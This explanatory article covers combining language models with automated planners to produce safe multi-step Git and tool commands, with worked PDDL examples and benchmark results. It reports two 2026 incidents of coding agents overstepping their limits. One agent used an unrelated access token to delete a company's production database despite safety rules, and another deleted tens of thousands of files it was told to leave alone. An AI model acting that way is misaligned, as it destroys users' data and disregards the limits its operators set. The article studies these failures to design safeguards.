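# Combining language models with automated planners to carry out multi-step software commands safely

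## Why a language model is paired with a planner

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text, and it can turn a request in plain English into commands for a computer to run. An automated planner, an older kind of program, uses a formal description of what each available action requires and changes to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been combining the two, using the model to handle the language and the planner, or a related checking program, to handle the steps and their order. They hope to get long command sequences right and to keep an agent (a model that can run commands itself) from taking a step that breaks something.

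A task that sounds simple can take many commands in Git, the tool most programmers use to keep track of versions of their files. Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2026) give an example in *Git-Assistant*, which introduces a system they built at JPMorgan's AI research group. A programmer types "add my modified files to the latest version of feature_1 and push them". This sounds like one or two operations, but it takes eight commands in the situation they describe.

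### One request, eight commands

A Git repository holds a project's files and their history. Each entry in the history is a commit, a saved version of the project. A branch is a named line of commits that lets a programmer work on one feature without disturbing the others. Teams usually keep a shared copy of the repository, the remote, on a server and name it `origin`. Programmers push their own commits to the remote and pull other people's from it. Because everyone works on a private copy, a local branch can fall behind its remote counterpart or run ahead of it. If it does both, the two have diverged. Uncommitted changes are edits to the programmer's files that aren't yet in any commit. Git can put these in a temporary store, the stash, and bring them back later.

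In the example, a programmer named Alice is on the branch feature_2. She has uncommitted changes to files that exist on several branches, and her copy of feature_1 is behind the remote.

1. `git fetch origin` downloads the record of what colleagues have pushed, without touching Alice's files.
2. `git stash` puts her uncommitted changes aside.
3. `git checkout feature_1` switches to the branch she named. With the changes still in place Git would block the switch, because switching would overwrite them.
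4. `git pull origin feature_1` brings her copy of the branch up to date, which is what "latest version" means.
5. `git stash pop` brings the changes back, now on top of feature_1. If a colleague has edited the same lines there is a conflict, and Alice has to sort it out by hand.
6. `git add -u` selects the modified files for the next commit and leaves out any file Git is not already tracking.
7. `git commit` records them, with a message.
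8. `git push origin feature_1` sends the new commit to the server.

The first two commands could swap places, but almost none of the others could. If Alice restores her stashed changes before pulling, the pull can fail for the same reason the checkout would have. If she commits before pulling, her branch and the remote one diverge. Neither the stash nor the switch of branch is in the request, but the state of the repository makes both necessary.

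Alice could also commit her changes on feature_2 and then merge that branch into feature_1. This puts the files where she wants them, but it leaves a commit on feature_2 that she didn't ask for, and the merge brings over whatever else was on that branch. Whether this is a correct answer depends on how one reads the request.

### What goes wrong when the model writes the commands alone

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Git and can write all eight commands. Their mistakes are mostly about the conditions each command needs in order to work. When Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write the commands by itself, the most common failure was a checkout or pull blocked by uncommitted changes. Adding a description of the repository to the prompt prevented most of the failed pulls but not the failed checkouts. The model also used options that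 don't exist, such as "-noedit" for a rebase (the command that moves a branch's commits on top of another branch). A version of the same assistant that used a planner reached the intended state on 81 of 100 basic requests, compared with 19 for the model given the repository description.

Most of these mistakes are harmless on their own, since Git prints an error message and changes nothing. But they can cause harm if the rest of the list runs anyway. For example, after a failed checkout Alice is still on feature_2, so `git commit` will record her work there.

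Other commands succeed but do damage. A reset, which rolls a branch back to an earlier commit, can permanently delete uncommitted changes. A programmer who rebases commits that are already on the server, or squashes several of them into one, has to push with the "force" option, which replaces the history there and, if done carelessly, can remove a colleague's commits. The error rate is the share of tasks in which a command fails or the planner finds no plan. It excludes unsafe actions, which are calls that run successfully but cause harm or break a rule, so a system can have a low error rate and still take unsafe actions.

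Two incidents in 2026 are real examples of unsafe actions. On April 24 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test version of the software when it tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, for a volume that held the live data. All this took nine seconds. Crane said that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules.

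In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the provider, explained that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately, with no way to undo them, although its dashboard allowed users 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on April 27 in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

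The September incident is known only from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Its task was to rebuild a test copy of the project. That copy contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk, and the agent followed them into the working files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian, adds that the copy had 614 junctions, that ten earlier repair jobs had gone through without trouble, and that the developer had told the agent to leave the original environment unchanged. The agent deleted about 55,550 files, but only some 7,300 should have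 been deleted. Git could still list thousands of the other files by name, but it could not restore them because the deletion had also removed their stored contents.

Neither incident shows whether a planner would have helped. One agent did not take into account that the volume served the live system, and the other that the folders were pointers. A planner would have ruled out either deletion only if its description of the system included the relevant fact and treated it as a reason to forbid deleting. In the PocketOS case, the agent would also have had to be unable to bypass the planner. The two cases do illustrate how weak a written instruction is as a safeguard. According to the people who instructed them, both agents had been told to be careful.

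### Classical planning

A planner works with conditions it cannot disregard. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, set out the standard definition, in which a planning problem has five parts:

- a finite set of states *S*, where each state fixes the value of every variable that describes the world;
- an initial state *s*₀;
- a set of goal states, usually given as a list of conditions that must all hold;
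- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *f*, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state.

Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. It is valid if the preconditions of *a*₁ hold in *s*₀, the preconditions of *a*₂ hold in the next state *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *a*₁), and so on, and if every goal condition holds in the last state *s*ₙ.

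A cut-down version of Alice's problem shows how this produces the steps she did not mention. Let the state record only which branch she is on, whether her files contain uncommitted changes, and whether feature_1 is up to date. At the start she is on feature_2, with changes, and feature_1 is behind. The goal is to be on feature_1 with the branch up to date. Give the planner three actions:

- Stash requires uncommitted changes, and its effect is to leave the files clean.
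- Checkout requires clean files, and its effect is to put her on feature_1.
- Pull requires clean files and that she be on feature_1, and its effect is to bring the branch up to date.

Only stash is possible in the initial state, because the preconditions of checkout and pull are false, even though the goal seems to call for checkout. Stash makes checkout possible, and checkout makes pull possible, so the planner returns stash, checkout and pull, in that order. A planner that works through the states in this way cannot return checkout first. If we add the goal that her changes end up in a commit on the remote feature_1, along with the actions that make this possible, the rest of the eight commands follow by the same reasoning.

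Liu and colleagues point out that most classical planners are sound and complete, meaning that any plan they return is logically correct and that they will return one if one exists. Given enough time, many can also find the shortest plan or the one that uses the fewest resources. These guarantees are relative to the action model, the formal description of what each command requires and changes. If the model doesn't include the requirement that files be clean before checkout, the planner will return the same failing sequence every time.

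The approach goes back to STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. It was the planner for Shakey, the first robot to have one. STRIPS represented an action by its preconditions and the facts it adds to or deletes from the state, and planners still do much the same. In 1998 a group including Drew McDermott and Malik Ghallab released the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which became the standard notation. PDDL splits a problem into a domain file, which holds the action model, and a problem file, which lists the objects involved, the initial state and the goal. For Git, someone writes the domain file once, and each new request needs only a new problem file.

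A person would still have to write a formal file to push some edits, which nobody would do. Liu and colleagues designed LLM+P to solve this problem, on the premise that PDDL is another language and language models are good at translating. The model reads an English description of the situation and writes the problem file. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, then finds a plan, and the model translates it back into English. A human expert supplies the domain file beforehand, along with one worked example of a description and its problem file.

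One of the paper's examples shows the kind of mistake a planner avoids. GPT-4 has to rearrange a tower of five blocks. It begins sensibly by moving block 5 to the table and block 3 onto block 5. Two moves later it puts block 2 on block 5 as well, though the rules allow only one block directly on top of another. Checking out a branch over uncommitted changes is a similar mistake. The planner, given the problem file, put block 2 on the table and finished in twelve small steps.

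Liu and colleagues tried the method on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from past planning competitions. The table shows the percentage of tasks where each approach produced a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest. GPT-4 was given a worked example for the results in both columns.

| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the problem, planner solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 30 | 90 |
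| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Storing crates with hoists | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |

Most of the failures with the planner came from faulty problem files. The combined system scored zero on floor tiles because GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles are connected, so the planner could not find a plan. Without the worked example, the combined system solved no tasks in any domain. In one file written without the example, GPT-4 made up a predicate and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The model can still cause failures, but here it tends to give the planner an unsolvable problem, which is better than producing a plausible plan that breaks halfway.

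Liu and colleagues also tried search without a planner. They used a method called Tree of Thoughts, in which GPT-4 proposed possible next actions at each step and then judged the resulting partial plans. It solved 20 percent of the room tasks, 5 percent of the block tasks and none of the others, which was worse than simply asking for a plan. This was partly because search helps when something tracks the state exactly, and GPT-4 often failed to detect whether a plan had reached the goal. The many calls to the model also used up the time limit.

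These tests used the September 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of the gap is out of date. Pairing a language model with a planner has held up better, and Git-Assistant uses a version of this arrangement.

### Three ways to divide the work

The systems that combine a model with symbolic tools differ mainly in who writes the plan.

In LLM+P and Git-Assistant, the planner works out the steps, and the model states what the user wants in formal terms. The model does less in Git-Assistant than in LLM+P. An ordinary program inspects the repository and writes the initial state, and the model supplies only the goal and any new names that the request mentions. The model therefore cannot leave a fact out of the initial state, which was the usual cause of failure in LLM+P. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues argue that naming a goal such as "feature_1 merged into master" is much easier than working out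 the steps, since the goal is close to what the user said. A misread goal can still do harm. If the model takes "my modified files" to include files that Git has never tracked, the planner will return a valid plan that publishes Alice's private notes.

In another arrangement, the model writes the plan and a verifier checks it. The verifier steps through the plan, checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the goal holds at the end. VAL, a program from 2004, does this for PDDL plans. A verifier can also work from a specification, a formal rule such as "check eligibility before cancelling", and reject any sequence that breaks it. A runtime monitor can make the same check during execution by inspecting each call just before it runs. Such rules can be quicker to write than a complete action model because they only need to cover what must not happen. They also guarantee less, since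 a sequence can obey every rule and still fail to do what the user asked. When the verifier rejects a plan, the model has to write a better one, and it may not succeed.

In the remaining arrangement, the planner is one of several tools that the model can call as needed. *Toward PDDL Planning Copilot* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot that works this way. It has one planner for ordinary problems, another for problems with numeric quantities, the plan validator VAL, and a simulator that lists the state after each action. The user supplies finished PDDL files and asks in English for a plan, a check or a simulation. The model picks the tool, reads its output and answers.

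The main test used problems from ten planning domains, each with five wordings of the request. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b solved 28 percent of the planning requests without tools and 78 percent with them. Qwen3:4b, a much smaller model from Alibaba, went from 4 to 78 percent. On simulation, where the model has to follow the state through a whole plan, gpt-oss:20b rose from zero to 80 percent. Because the PDDL files were ready-made, these figures measure how well a model uses a planner but don't measure how well it translates a request into PDDL.

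Benyamin and colleagues also compared the Copilot, using gpt-oss:20b, with GPT-5, which was new at the time. On five planning problems, the Copilot solved four and GPT-5 solved three, after writing its own program to read the files. Five problems are too few to rank the two. The Copilot failed on one problem because the model could not work out which planner to run. Wrong choices of planner were more common with numeric problems, and success fell as a single request called for more tools in a row.

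This arrangement is the easiest to add to an existing chatbot, but it gives the weakest guarantee because the model decides whether to run the planner. Benyamin and colleagues use a prompt to instruct the model to call the tools and never make up a plan itself. Like Crane's safety rules, this is an instruction that the model can fail to follow.

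## Describing the system's state and what each command changes

A planner and a verifier that checks preconditions both use the same descriptions of the system's present state and the action model. Neither program checks either description against the real system, so a mistake in one carries through to the plan.

### Reading the repository

Git-Assistant leaves the state to a module named the Observer, which contains no language model. When a request comes in, the Observer runs Git's own commands, with the help of a Python library, and collects:

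- the current branch, and which files are modified or untracked (new to Git);
- where each branch exists, whether on Alice's machine, on the server or on both;
- whether each local branch is level with its remote counterpart, ahead of it, behind it or diverged from it;
- the identifier and author of the latest commit on each branch;
- a text drawing of the commit history.

Fixed code then turns everything except the drawing into PDDL facts. For example, Model AI Assignments' *Git planner*, an exercise for students on introductory AI courses, starts from the short form of Git's status report, which puts a status code before each file name. The line `?? a.txt` becomes the fact `(untracked "a.txt")`. An `A` before b.txt means the file is new and already selected for the next commit, so that line becomes `(added-to-index "b.txt")`. These lines need no interpretation, so the step needs no language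 model.

Code that reads the system's state can still produce an incomplete or outdated description. A local repository records the server's state only as of the last fetch, so a branch can look level with its remote counterpart when a colleague pushed to it an hour ago. Unless the code fetches first, the planner works from outdated information. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues also note that their model does not track deleted files across branches. It assumes that every earlier operation finished, so it cannot describe a repository stuck halfway through a merge, a situation in which a programmer is likely to want help. Reading the state also takes longer in a large repository, because Git's own commands run more slowly there.

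Git commands often create branches and commits, but an action in PDDL cannot add to the problem file's list of objects. Git-Assistant works around this by including a placeholder object in the problem file, `new_branch`, for a branch that doesn't exist yet. If the user asks for a branch named feature-ui, the language model supplies that name, and the system fills it in when it turns the plan into commands. An example in the prompt treats a future commit in the same way. A 2024 doctoral thesis, summarised in University of Basel's *Completed Theses*, instead proposes changing the formalism so that an action's effects can create objects. In its experiments, this change did not slow down Powerlifted, the planner built for the thesis.

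### The actions Git-Assistant can choose from

Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues wrote Git-Assistant's action model by hand. It has 25 actions in four consecutive phases, and most actions correspond to a single Git command.

| Phase | What the planner can do |
|---|---|
| Start | Stash uncommitted changes; fetch, which opens the next phase |
| Updating | Pull a branch that is behind, or one that has diverged |
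| Operating | Select modified, untracked or named files; commit; merge; rebase; squash commits; reset a branch; add a tag |
| Pushing | Push commits, a new branch or a diverged branch; force a push; restore the stash |
| Any phase | Create a branch; switch to a local or remote branch |

The current phase is a fact in the state like any other, and each action is possible only in its own phase. Two of the 25 actions run no Git command and only move the plan to the next phase, from updating to operating or from operating to pushing. Because no action moves it back, the planner never searches plans that pull after committing. This leaves far fewer sequences to search, and it matches the sensible routine of getting the latest version, doing the work and then sharing it.

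The phases also impose a fixed order on the work. Taken literally, they rule out the eight commands in Alice's example, which come from the same paper. Those commands restore the stash before the commit, but the paper's table of actions allows restoring only in the pushing phase, after committing is over. The domain file may be more permissive than the table. Either way, a fixed order that suits most requests can exclude the best plan for others, and the planner cannot detect when this happens.

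Several commands are represented by more than one action. Pull has two versions, because pulling into a branch that is only behind adds the missing commits, while pulling into a diverged branch has to combine two lines of work. Push has four versions. Splitting commands this way lets each action have simple preconditions and definite effects, which suits a planner better than a single action whose result depends on circumstances.

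Git-Assistant's largest simplification is in how it represents a project's history. Every commit in Git points back to the commit or commits it came from, so the history forms a graph that may have many thousands of nodes. Squashing or undoing commits changes this graph. A planner that used the whole graph would need facts for every commit and link. Git-Assistant instead gives the planner a list of the commits that it can safely squash or revert. This keeps the problem small, but ordinary code has to decide which commits are safe before planning starts, and the planner can't check that decision.

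*Modelling Git Operations as Planning Problems* (Bachmann, 2021), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Basel, formally defines a subset of the Git commands that alter the history and expresses each one in PDDL as a change to the graph of that history. Bachmann tried several ways of representing the graph and compared them by running a set of planners on each. The goal is also a graph, which shows the history as it should look at the end.

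Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues object that programmers don't usually think of what they want as a target graph, and that Bachmann's model covers mainly local changes, with no push or pull. Both objections are fair for an assistant that takes requests in English. Alice knows she wants her edits on the latest feature_1, but to draw the resulting history she would have to know whether the plan commits directly or merges. A language model could perhaps draw it for her, but it would then have to work out much of the plan itself, which language models do badly. Bachmann's model is the more expressive of the two for requests about the history itself, such as a particular rearrangement of old commits.

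### A toy model of Alice's problem

The model below is much simpler than either of these, and simpler than Git. It extends the three-action example given earlier so that Alice's changes can reach the server. It uses six kinds of fact:

- `(on b)`: branch b is checked out.
- `(dirty)`: Alice's files contain uncommitted changes.
- `(stashed)`: her changes are in the stash.
- `(behind b)`: the remote copy of b has commits that the local copy lacks.
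- `(unpushed b)`: the local copy of b has commits that the remote copy lacks.
- `(published b)`: Alice has pushed new commits to b.

At the start, `(on feature_2)`, `(dirty)` and `(behind feature_1)` are true. PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so nothing is in the stash and feature_1 has no unpushed commits. This convention keeps the state description short, but if the state reader overlooks Alice's uncommitted changes, the planner will plan as if she has none.

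The goal is `(published feature_1)`. There are six actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| stash | dirty | not dirty; stashed |
| checkout b | not dirty | on b; no longer on the previous branch |
| pull b | on b; behind b; not dirty; not unpushed b | not behind b |
| pop | stashed | dirty; not stashed |
| commit b | on b; dirty | not dirty; unpushed b |
| push b | on b; unpushed b; not behind b | not unpushed b; published b |

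In PDDL, the pull action looks like this:

```
(:action pull
  :parameters (?b - branch)
  :precondition (and (on ?b)
                     (behind ?b)
                     (not (dirty))
                     (not (unpushed ?b)))
  :effect (not (behind ?b)))
```

`?b` is a placeholder that the planner replaces with a particular branch, so one definition covers every branch in the repository. The precondition joins four conditions with `and`. The effect makes one fact false, and everything it doesn't mention stays the same. Pulling therefore leaves Alice on the same branch and her stash untouched.

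When `behind` and `unpushed` both hold, the branch has diverged. If Alice stashes her changes, checks out feature_1, and then restores and commits them without pulling, feature_1 ends up both behind and unpushed. In the model, she cannot pull because there are unpushed commits, and she cannot push because the branch is behind, so she can never reach the goal. In real Git she could still pull and combine the two lines of work, and Git-Assistant has an action for this.

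The toy model differs from Git in other ways too. It treats `git add` as part of the commit. It blocks every checkout when there are uncommitted changes, while Git blocks a checkout only if it would overwrite them. It assumes that restoring the stash never causes a conflict and that the facts about the remote are up to date, so it has no fetch.

### Why the text of a command is not enough

Whether `checkout` works depends on a fact that isn't in the command, and whether a command is safe can depend on such a fact too. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits to tracked files. Alice loses nothing if she has no such edits, but she loses a day's work if she has spent the day editing those files without committing.

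Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, measured how this affects safety checks on commands to industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory machines. One command sets a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. It is acceptable when the machine's light curtain (a beam that detects a person reaching in) is clear, but not when something blocks it.

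Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of cases in this way. Each pair has the same command but two different machine states, one in which the command should be allowed and one in which it should be denied. In 12 of the pairs, the two states differ in a single value, such as the level in a tank or the lock on a door. The pairs involve a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The rules for the filling station came from a real control program, and the researchers made up the rules for the other two.

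Four language models with public weights judged each case under three conditions. They saw the command alone, then the command with the safety rules, and finally the command with the rules and the machine's current values. Each model answered five times per case, and its most frequent answer counted. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both halves right.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
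|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without state were luck, because the two prompts in each pair were then identical and their answers could differ only through random variation between calls.

An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden the fact that neither Mistral Small nor Mistral 7B could tell safe cases from unsafe ones when given only the command. The full set had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. Mistral Small denied everything and so scored 33 out of 50, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 17. If the set had contained more safe cases than unsafe ones, Mistral 7B would have scored higher.

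No improvement in the model can fix this. A filter that receives only the text gives the same answer to both halves of a pair, and the right answers are opposite, so it gets exactly one right. Answering at random doesn't raise the average. If the filter answers "allow" with probability *q*, it is right about the safe case with probability *q* and about the unsafe case with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected number of correct answers is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 for any *q*.

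Two commercial-style content filters, which screen text for harmful requests, had the same limitation. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depends on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands, so its results were not evidence that it could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. Rules alone did help when the problem was visible in the text, such as a requested value outside the permitted range. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 such commands without the rules and 32 with them.

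The scores are weak evidence. The four models are small and well behind the best ones available when the study came out in November 2026, and 15 pairs is a very small sample. The state values were also complete and correct, which may not be true of a real sensor's readings. But the argument about identical inputs applies to any model, regardless of size. It also applies to the PocketOS deletion, because a call to delete a volume looks the same whether the volume holds test data or a company's bookings.

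Supplying the state makes a correct decision possible but doesn't guarantee it. Llama 3.1 received all the necessary information and still denied 94 percent of the cases. A simple program that applied the rules to the state values got all 15 pairs right. That result was certain because the same rules had defined the right answers, but it confirms that the inputs were sufficient. It also supports using such a program for the check once someone has written the rules down.

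### Who writes the model for hundreds of tools

Writing the rules down is slow work, even for Git. According to Model AI Assignments, the hardest part of the Git exercise for students is expressing preconditions and effects in a form that planners accept. The exercise covers five commands on one local repository, with no branches and no remote. The teachers' guide includes a warning that adding more of Git could easily turn the exercise into a research project lasting a semester or a year.

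The hard reset takes no file name, so the description of its effects has to cover every file in the repository, and those effects differ from file to file. The reset deletes a new file that the user has selected for the next commit, but leaves an untracked file in place. Expressing this in PDDL takes a quantifier ("for every file") combined with a condition ("if it has been selected").

An agent doing office work may have hundreds of tools for calendars, email, documents and databases, and their makers change them without notice. Each tool usually comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments. It explains how to call the tool, but not when to call it or what the call will change. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to write a contract for each tool that lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label (low,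 medium or high) and an optional cost estimate.

The model can draw on the tool's name, description, schema and documentation, and on execution traces. A trace records the state before a call, the call itself, its output, whether it succeeded and the state afterwards. Comparing the two states shows directly what the tool did. A checking step then maps the model's wording onto a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" in one contract and a synonym in another become the same fact. It rejects anything that doesn't fit.

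Babu and Iyer tested this on a synthetic collection of 100 tools, many of them decoys that resembled the right tool or belonged to another job. At each step, a filter rather than a classical planner used the contracts to pick the tool needed next, and the agent saw only that tool. Four language models then attempted 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files.

| What the agent could see | Tasks completed |
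|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 77.5% |
| Five tools chosen by keyword | 62.0% |
| One tool, chosen with hand-written contracts | 99.0% |
| One tool, chosen with learned contracts | 98.0% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dropped from 96 to 92 percent. The others did equally well with either set of contracts. Showing one tool instead of 100 also cut the text the models had to process by about 90 percent. Babu and Iyer excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, from these averages because it failed nearly every task even with hand-written contracts. It apparently failed because it could not format its calls properly.

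Contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the documentation alone led the filter to the right next tool in 84.1 percent of 283 steps. When the model also had traces, the figure was 100 percent. Several models made the same mistake in describing a calendar search. They wrote that it produces a list of events, as a human reader would, but the next tool in the chain needed the identifier of one particular event. When a contract left out the identifier, the filter could not connect the search to the update that follows it.

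These results are weaker evidence about real tools. The tools' outputs were mocked, so no tool timed out, refused permission or changed its behaviour. The traces came mostly from correct runs of the benchmark's tasks, so they showed the tools being used much as they would be in the test. Logs from a real company would have more gaps. Successful runs are also poor evidence about preconditions, because only a failed call, such as a checkout that Git refuses, shows that a required condition was missing. Someone also had to define the vocabulary of facts beforehand, which is much of the work of writing an action model.

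Even with full documentation, the models inferred risk labels correctly only about 67 percent of the time on average, while their preconditions were almost perfect. This supports Babu and Iyer's view that people should review the contracts for any tool that sends, deletes or shares things. The contract format is also limited because it lists the facts that a tool produces but has no place for the facts it makes false. A contract could record that `git stash` creates an entry in the stash, but not that Alice's files lose their changes. Only the risk label would show that a tool deletes things. Someone would have to add these negative effects before compiling a catalogue of contracts into a proper PDDL domain.

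### Generating a full action model

A PDDL domain does include negative effects, and researchers have tried for several years to get language models to write domains from descriptions. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) reviewed about 80 papers in *LLMs as Planning Modelers* and concluded that writing the domain is inherently harder than writing the initial state and goal. Most of the methods they reviewed produce only one domain, which may leave out constraints that the user took for granted.

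In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (November 2026) give the language model each action's name and parameters and a short description of what it changes. A conventional language parser first extracts simple relations from the text, such as "robot at room", and looks up the words in two dictionaries of meaning. The language model then uses the results to draft one action at a time.

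After each draft, a rule-based program checks the syntax and a language model looks for inconsistencies in meaning. A typical inconsistency is using both `tile-clear` and `tile-free` for the same fact. A planner treats the two names as unrelated, so if one action makes a tile "free" and the next requires it to be "clear", the first action doesn't meet that requirement.

When all the actions are ready, the system gives several planners the whole domain and one sample problem. If any planner finds a plan, the work is finished. If none does, two language-model agents study the planners' error messages, propose repairs and debate them, and a third agent turns the result into instructions for another draft.

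On ten domains from planning competitions, planners solved 95 percent of the test problems with finished models written by DeepSeek-v4-flash and 93 percent with those written by GPT-5-mini. With models written in a single attempt and without any of the checks, they solved 53 and 71 percent, respectively. Almost all the remaining failures were in Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain, where planners using the finished models solved 47 and 33 percent of the problems. Barman's actions have 109 preconditions and effects in total, compared with 14 in the simplest domain. The other methods tested solved no Barman problems, so these results are progress, but a realistic model of Git or a cloud provider would be closer to Barman than to the easy domains.

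The solving rate also overstates the models' accuracy, because it counts a problem as solved when a planner finds a plan under the generated model, even if that plan would fail in the original domain. Liu, Kong and colleagues separately compared the generated models with the originals and found that the generated models included 97 percent of the original effects on average. In the Movie domain they included only 85 percent, yet planners solved every problem. Some omissions are harmless, but others make planning easier by removing effects that would have blocked a plan. Drafting can also end without correcting these omissions, because it stops as soon as a planner succeeds.

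### When an effect is missing

The consequences of a missing effect depend on whether the planner needed it. Suppose the toy model omits the fact that pulling brings a branch up to date. In the model, feature_1 then stays behind forever, and the precondition for pushing never holds. The planner will report that no plan exists for any request to publish work on a branch that is behind. The mistake may take a while to trace, because planners often give the same message for a syntax error. But Alice's files remain unchanged, and someone will eventually investigate the failure.

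Leaving a harmful effect out of the model is worse. Suppose Alice has created two files and selected both for her next commit, and now asks to unselect them but keep them. With the actions from the student exercise, the right plan is two commands, an ordinary reset for each file. Suppose also that whoever wrote the model recorded that a hard reset clears the selection but forgot that it deletes new files. According to this model, one hard reset has the same result as the two ordinary ones.

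A planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose the hard reset. Its domain file doesn't represent the risk, so more careful planning wouldn't avoid it. Because all requests share that file, the planner will make the same choice for every similar request, whereas a language model writing commands on its own might make this mistake only some of the time. A verifier that uses the same action model will also approve the plan. Git then runs the command without an error message, and both of Alice's files are lost.

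## Turning a request into a formal goal

In Git-Assistant, the action model is fixed in advance and ordinary code supplies the initial state, so Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues need the language model only to derive the goal from what the user typed.

### What the model receives and returns

The model's prompt contains the predicates it may use, rules for interpreting requests, worked examples, PDDL facts describing the current repository, and the user's request. The model first lists in English what the user appears to want. It then returns a list of goal facts and a mapping from placeholder objects in the PDDL to real names, but writes no commands.

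For example, a programmer on master asks for a branch named feature-ui, created from "my current branch". The model returns one goal fact, `(created_from new_branch master)`, and maps the placeholder `new_branch` to "feature-ui". Because the request doesn't name master, the model has to find it in the repository facts.

One worked example in the prompt is a request, made from the branch feat1, to add fileA.txt and fileB.txt, commit them and push. The correct output has two goal facts. The first, `(commited_content c_new0 feat1 specific)` (the spelling is the paper's), requires a new commit on feat1 that contains the two files. Here `c_new0` stands for the future commit and `specific` for the files, whose real names are in the mapping. The second, `(last_commit origin/feat1 c_new0)`, requires the same commit to be the latest on the server's copy of the branch. Because `c_new0` appears in both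 facts, pushing some other commit would not satisfy the goal.

Several rules in the prompt cover things that users leave out. If a request involves a branch that is behind or has diverged, the model adds a goal that the branch be up to date, unless the user has asked otherwise. If there are uncommitted edits and the request doesn't mention them, it adds a goal that they stay in the working files. A person would know to leave the edits as they were, but without this goal the planner could stash them to switch branches and then stop, because nothing would require it to restore them.

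### Alice's goal

Alice wants her changes on the remote feature_1, which the toy model expresses as `(published feature_1)`. Because feature_1 starts with no unpushed commits, the planner can reach this goal only by committing her edits there and pushing them.

The same goal can go wrong in a slightly different repository. Suppose feature_1 has an old commit that Alice never pushed, and is not behind. The planner can make `(published feature_1)` true in three commands by stashing her edits, checking out feature_1 and pushing the old commit, but her edits are still in the stash. Adding clean files and an empty stash to the goal doesn't fix this, because the planner can commit the edits to feature_2, then switch branches and push the old commit.

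The toy vocabulary has no fact that records where the edits are, so a goal would have to rule out these detours one at a time. Git-Assistant's vocabulary is better here. Its goal for Alice would presumably be that a new commit on feature_1 contains the modified files and that this commit is the latest on origin/feature_1. How well a model can express a request therefore depends partly on the predicates that someone else chose.

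### Faulty syntax and wrong meaning

A goal with faulty syntax might have a missing bracket, a misspelt predicate or too few arguments. A parser, or a simple program that compares the goal with the domain file, finds these mistakes before the planner starts. The user gets an error message and the repository does not change.

A well-formed goal with the wrong meaning is more dangerous than a malformed one. In Git-Assistant's notation, `(merged master feature_1)` means that feature_1 has been merged into master. Suppose Alice asks to bring the latest work on master into her branch, feature_1, but the model swaps the names and produces this goal. If the predicate accepts any branch in either position, a parser will accept the goal. The planner will then find a valid plan for merging her unfinished feature into master, and a verifier that uses the same goal will confirm that the plan reaches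 it.

Git-Assistant's results suggest that most of its failures produce no error. With GPT-4o, it got 19 of 100 basic requests wrong. Three failed because the planner found no plan. In the other 16, every command ran without an error, but the repository ended up in the wrong state. Some of these 16 failures may come from faults in the action model rather than in the goal.

### Is naming the goal easier than working out the steps?

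Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues see two advantages in having a model name goals. Goals are close to what users say, and the model doesn't have to account for preconditions, such as being on the right branch. In Alice's case, the model writes a couple of facts instead of eight commands in the right order.

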